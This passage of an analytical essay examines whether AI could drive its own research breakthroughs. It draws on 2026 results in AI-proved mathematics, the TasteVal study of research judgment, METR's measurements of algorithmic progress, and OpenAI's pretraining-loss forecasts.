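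It could also make an explosion more abrupt. Companies already have very large computers, so a new idea of this kind would deliver its full advantage at once. If the transformer had arrived in 2025, it would not have needed years of growing compute to show its worth. Such ideas have also appeared since the transformer. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* points to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose most valuable innovations work best at scale. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips.

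Byrnes also suggests that if language-model researchers got close to the best learning algorithm of its type fairly quickly, researchers using the new method in his breakthrough scenario might do so too. The new method would then go through few years of slow refinement. He does not consider this strong evidence, and the argument depends on his low estimate of progress since the transformer.

### The claim that AI cannot invent its successor

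If AI can make the next breakthrough, the breakthrough scenario could become part of the trend scenario. Sarma and colleagues report a strong objection that current systems cannot invent the architecture that would surpass them. If so, a million AI researchers would refine today's methods to their limit and then make no further progress.

The programmers who built AlphaZero could not play Go anywhere near as well as it does, which disproves the argument that AI cannot make the next breakthrough because nobody can make something more capable than themselves. A better argument is that current systems lack the ability to find a new way to think about a problem. They learn from existing work and from tasks that a computer can score, so they might only ever find ideas close to what people already know.

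For a while the evidence seemed to support this. In April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that language models had memorised nearly every known fact but "haven't, as far as I know, made a single new discovery". METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) quotes him to show how quickly things changed.

### What the mathematical results show

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 were resolved in six months of 2026, during a wave of results by AI. That is more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a whole year was four. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's internal Claude models. Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) reports that the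 version for computer checking runs to about 17 million lines.

AI did not get these results mainly by searching for counterexamples, which would be a fairly mechanical way to settle a problem. Among djbinder's top 300 problems, counterexamples make up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of human results from the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 78 counterexamples, or 21 percent, in OpenAI's October 2026 batch of results on 372 problems.

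These numbers show that current systems can discover new things. But in each case people had already stated the problem and agreed on what would count as solving it. Inventing a framework is different. In the 1930s mathematicians wanted to know whether a mechanical procedure could decide every mathematical statement, but they had no exact definition of a mechanical procedure. Alan Turing supplied one, and computer science grew out of it.

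AI's proofs contain some new tools, but none on that scale. One paper in OpenAI's batch proves a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which rules out exceptions across a quarter of the region where they could have been. Leech and colleagues note that the paper introduces a new sieve (a technique for counting numbers such as primes) but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Another paper addresses whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions. People had been stuck trying to define the whole numbers in a particular way, and the model's proof did not need this step.

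In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says that two of the solutions by OpenAI's model use one of his own techniques. He had used it himself in several unexpected places, and he says the two problems the model applied it to "could not be farther apart". He calls the solutions deeply creative.

Researchers also found the transformer roughly by applying a known idea in a new way. Its central mechanism, attention, already existed as an addition to LSTMs. The inventors removed the LSTM, kept the attention, and could measure success by how well the result translated English into German and French. If AGI needs a discovery of this kind, researchers can state much of the problem in advance, for example as a test that rewards learning after training. In that case, the mathematical results are good evidence that AI could help find it. They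 are much weaker evidence that AI could produce a fundamental theory of intelligence, because people don't agree on what such a theory would have to contain.

The costs also differ. OpenAI's model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or about one in eleven, and Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost of each result at $100 to $1,000. A company can afford ten failures at that price, especially when a computer can check which attempts succeeded. If each test of a new training method cost $1 million and the success rate were the same, a success would cost about $11 million. The largest companies could afford that too, but there is no reason to expect the same success rate.

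### Research judgment and the search for better algorithms

When experiments take a lot of computing power, choosing the right ones matters a great deal. Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) measured this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model, so differences in programming skill did not affect the results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

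TasteVal is the most direct evidence against the view that AI can execute research but not guide it. It is also relevant to the shortage of computing power, because a researcher who learns the same amount from fewer experiments needs fewer chips. But the study's designers chose the tasks and the goals. A model that investigates a given question well might still be poor at recognising when the whole field is working on the wrong question. The eight tasks, which outside experts can attempt, are also much smaller than deciding how to use a data centre for a month.

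In its August 2026 note on discovery, METR looked for the effects of AI across whole fields. Reports of software vulnerabilities had risen sharply. The maintainers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed 6 in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. Progress in mathematics had probably sped up. But METR found no clear acceleration in seven series that track improvements in algorithms, including the NanoGPT contest and the chess program Stockfish, which kept gaining about 50 rating points a year.

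One of the seven series has since jumped. It tracks the exponent that describes how the work of multiplying two tables of numbers grows with their size. In August METR reported that people had lowered the best known exponent only from 2.3737 to 2.3713 since 2010. According to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), OpenAI published a method in October that lowers it to 2.25, and in November it released an AI-generated proof that no method can do better. Progress in this series consists of proofs, while progress in the others depends largely on engineering, where someone has to run each candidate to see whether it works.

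METR suggests several reasons for the lack of acceleration elsewhere. People may have spent much more on using AI to find vulnerabilities, or the problems in other areas may suit AI less well. Companies may also be keeping their best algorithms secret. METR points out that Anthropic limited how much one of its public models, Claude Fable 5, would help develop leading language models. The lack of acceleration in public results is therefore weak evidence about progress inside the companies, and METR's October findings at Anthropic suggest that private progress has been faster.

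METR has also tested AI agents on the NanoGPT contest without human help. It gave them a record from March 2026 to improve on, then compared their gains with what a person could achieve for the same money. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were only random variation. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real gains, and the best runs kept up with people up to a budget of about $3,000, beyond which people would have achieved more. METR estimates that each 1 percent improvement costs $2,500, so those runs gained little more than 1 percent. Companies have released several stronger models since, so the result mostly shows how recently agents began to make this kind of progress.

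### Whether pretraining could follow mathematics

In the post that disclosed OpenAI's pretraining losses, Jakub Pachocki wrote that pretraining could conceivably see a rapid series of fundamental advances, like the one in mathematics, as soon as 2027, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). He reports that groundbreaking mathematical results began with a model whose loss was about 0.76, and he expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

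How soon OpenAI gets there depends on which part of its record we extend. At the pace Cotra and Denain measured after February 2026, the loss would fall from 0.76 to that range in five or six months. At the pace before February, it would take about three years, and at the average pace for the whole period, between one and two years. What would happen at that point is even less certain. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted "which capabilities would fall where" on OpenAI's chart, and we can't infer the threshold for AI research from a single threshold for mathematics.

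OpenAI has some evidence that AI is already helping. Huxiu reports that the share of two- to four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents complete on their own rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October, and that Codex, its coding agent, contributed to some of its insights about pretraining. Pachocki knows more about these than outsiders do, but his company benefits from appearing close to great progress. Still, he published the figures while arguing for shared limits on how far companies should go.

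The comparison with mathematics is weakest for the discoveries that have mattered most. A computer can check a proof as soon as it is written, however important the theorem, but an advance like the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale, may look only slightly better in a small test. Byrnes suggests that researchers took years to correct the balance between model size and the amount of training text because the mistake mattered little until training runs became very large, and finding it required many expensive runs.

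AI researchers could partly avoid this problem by testing each idea at several small scales and looking for an advantage that grows. In the example where the advantage grows as C^0.25, it would triple when the run is a hundred times larger, which is enough to notice. A company would still need a much larger run to check whether the pattern continued.
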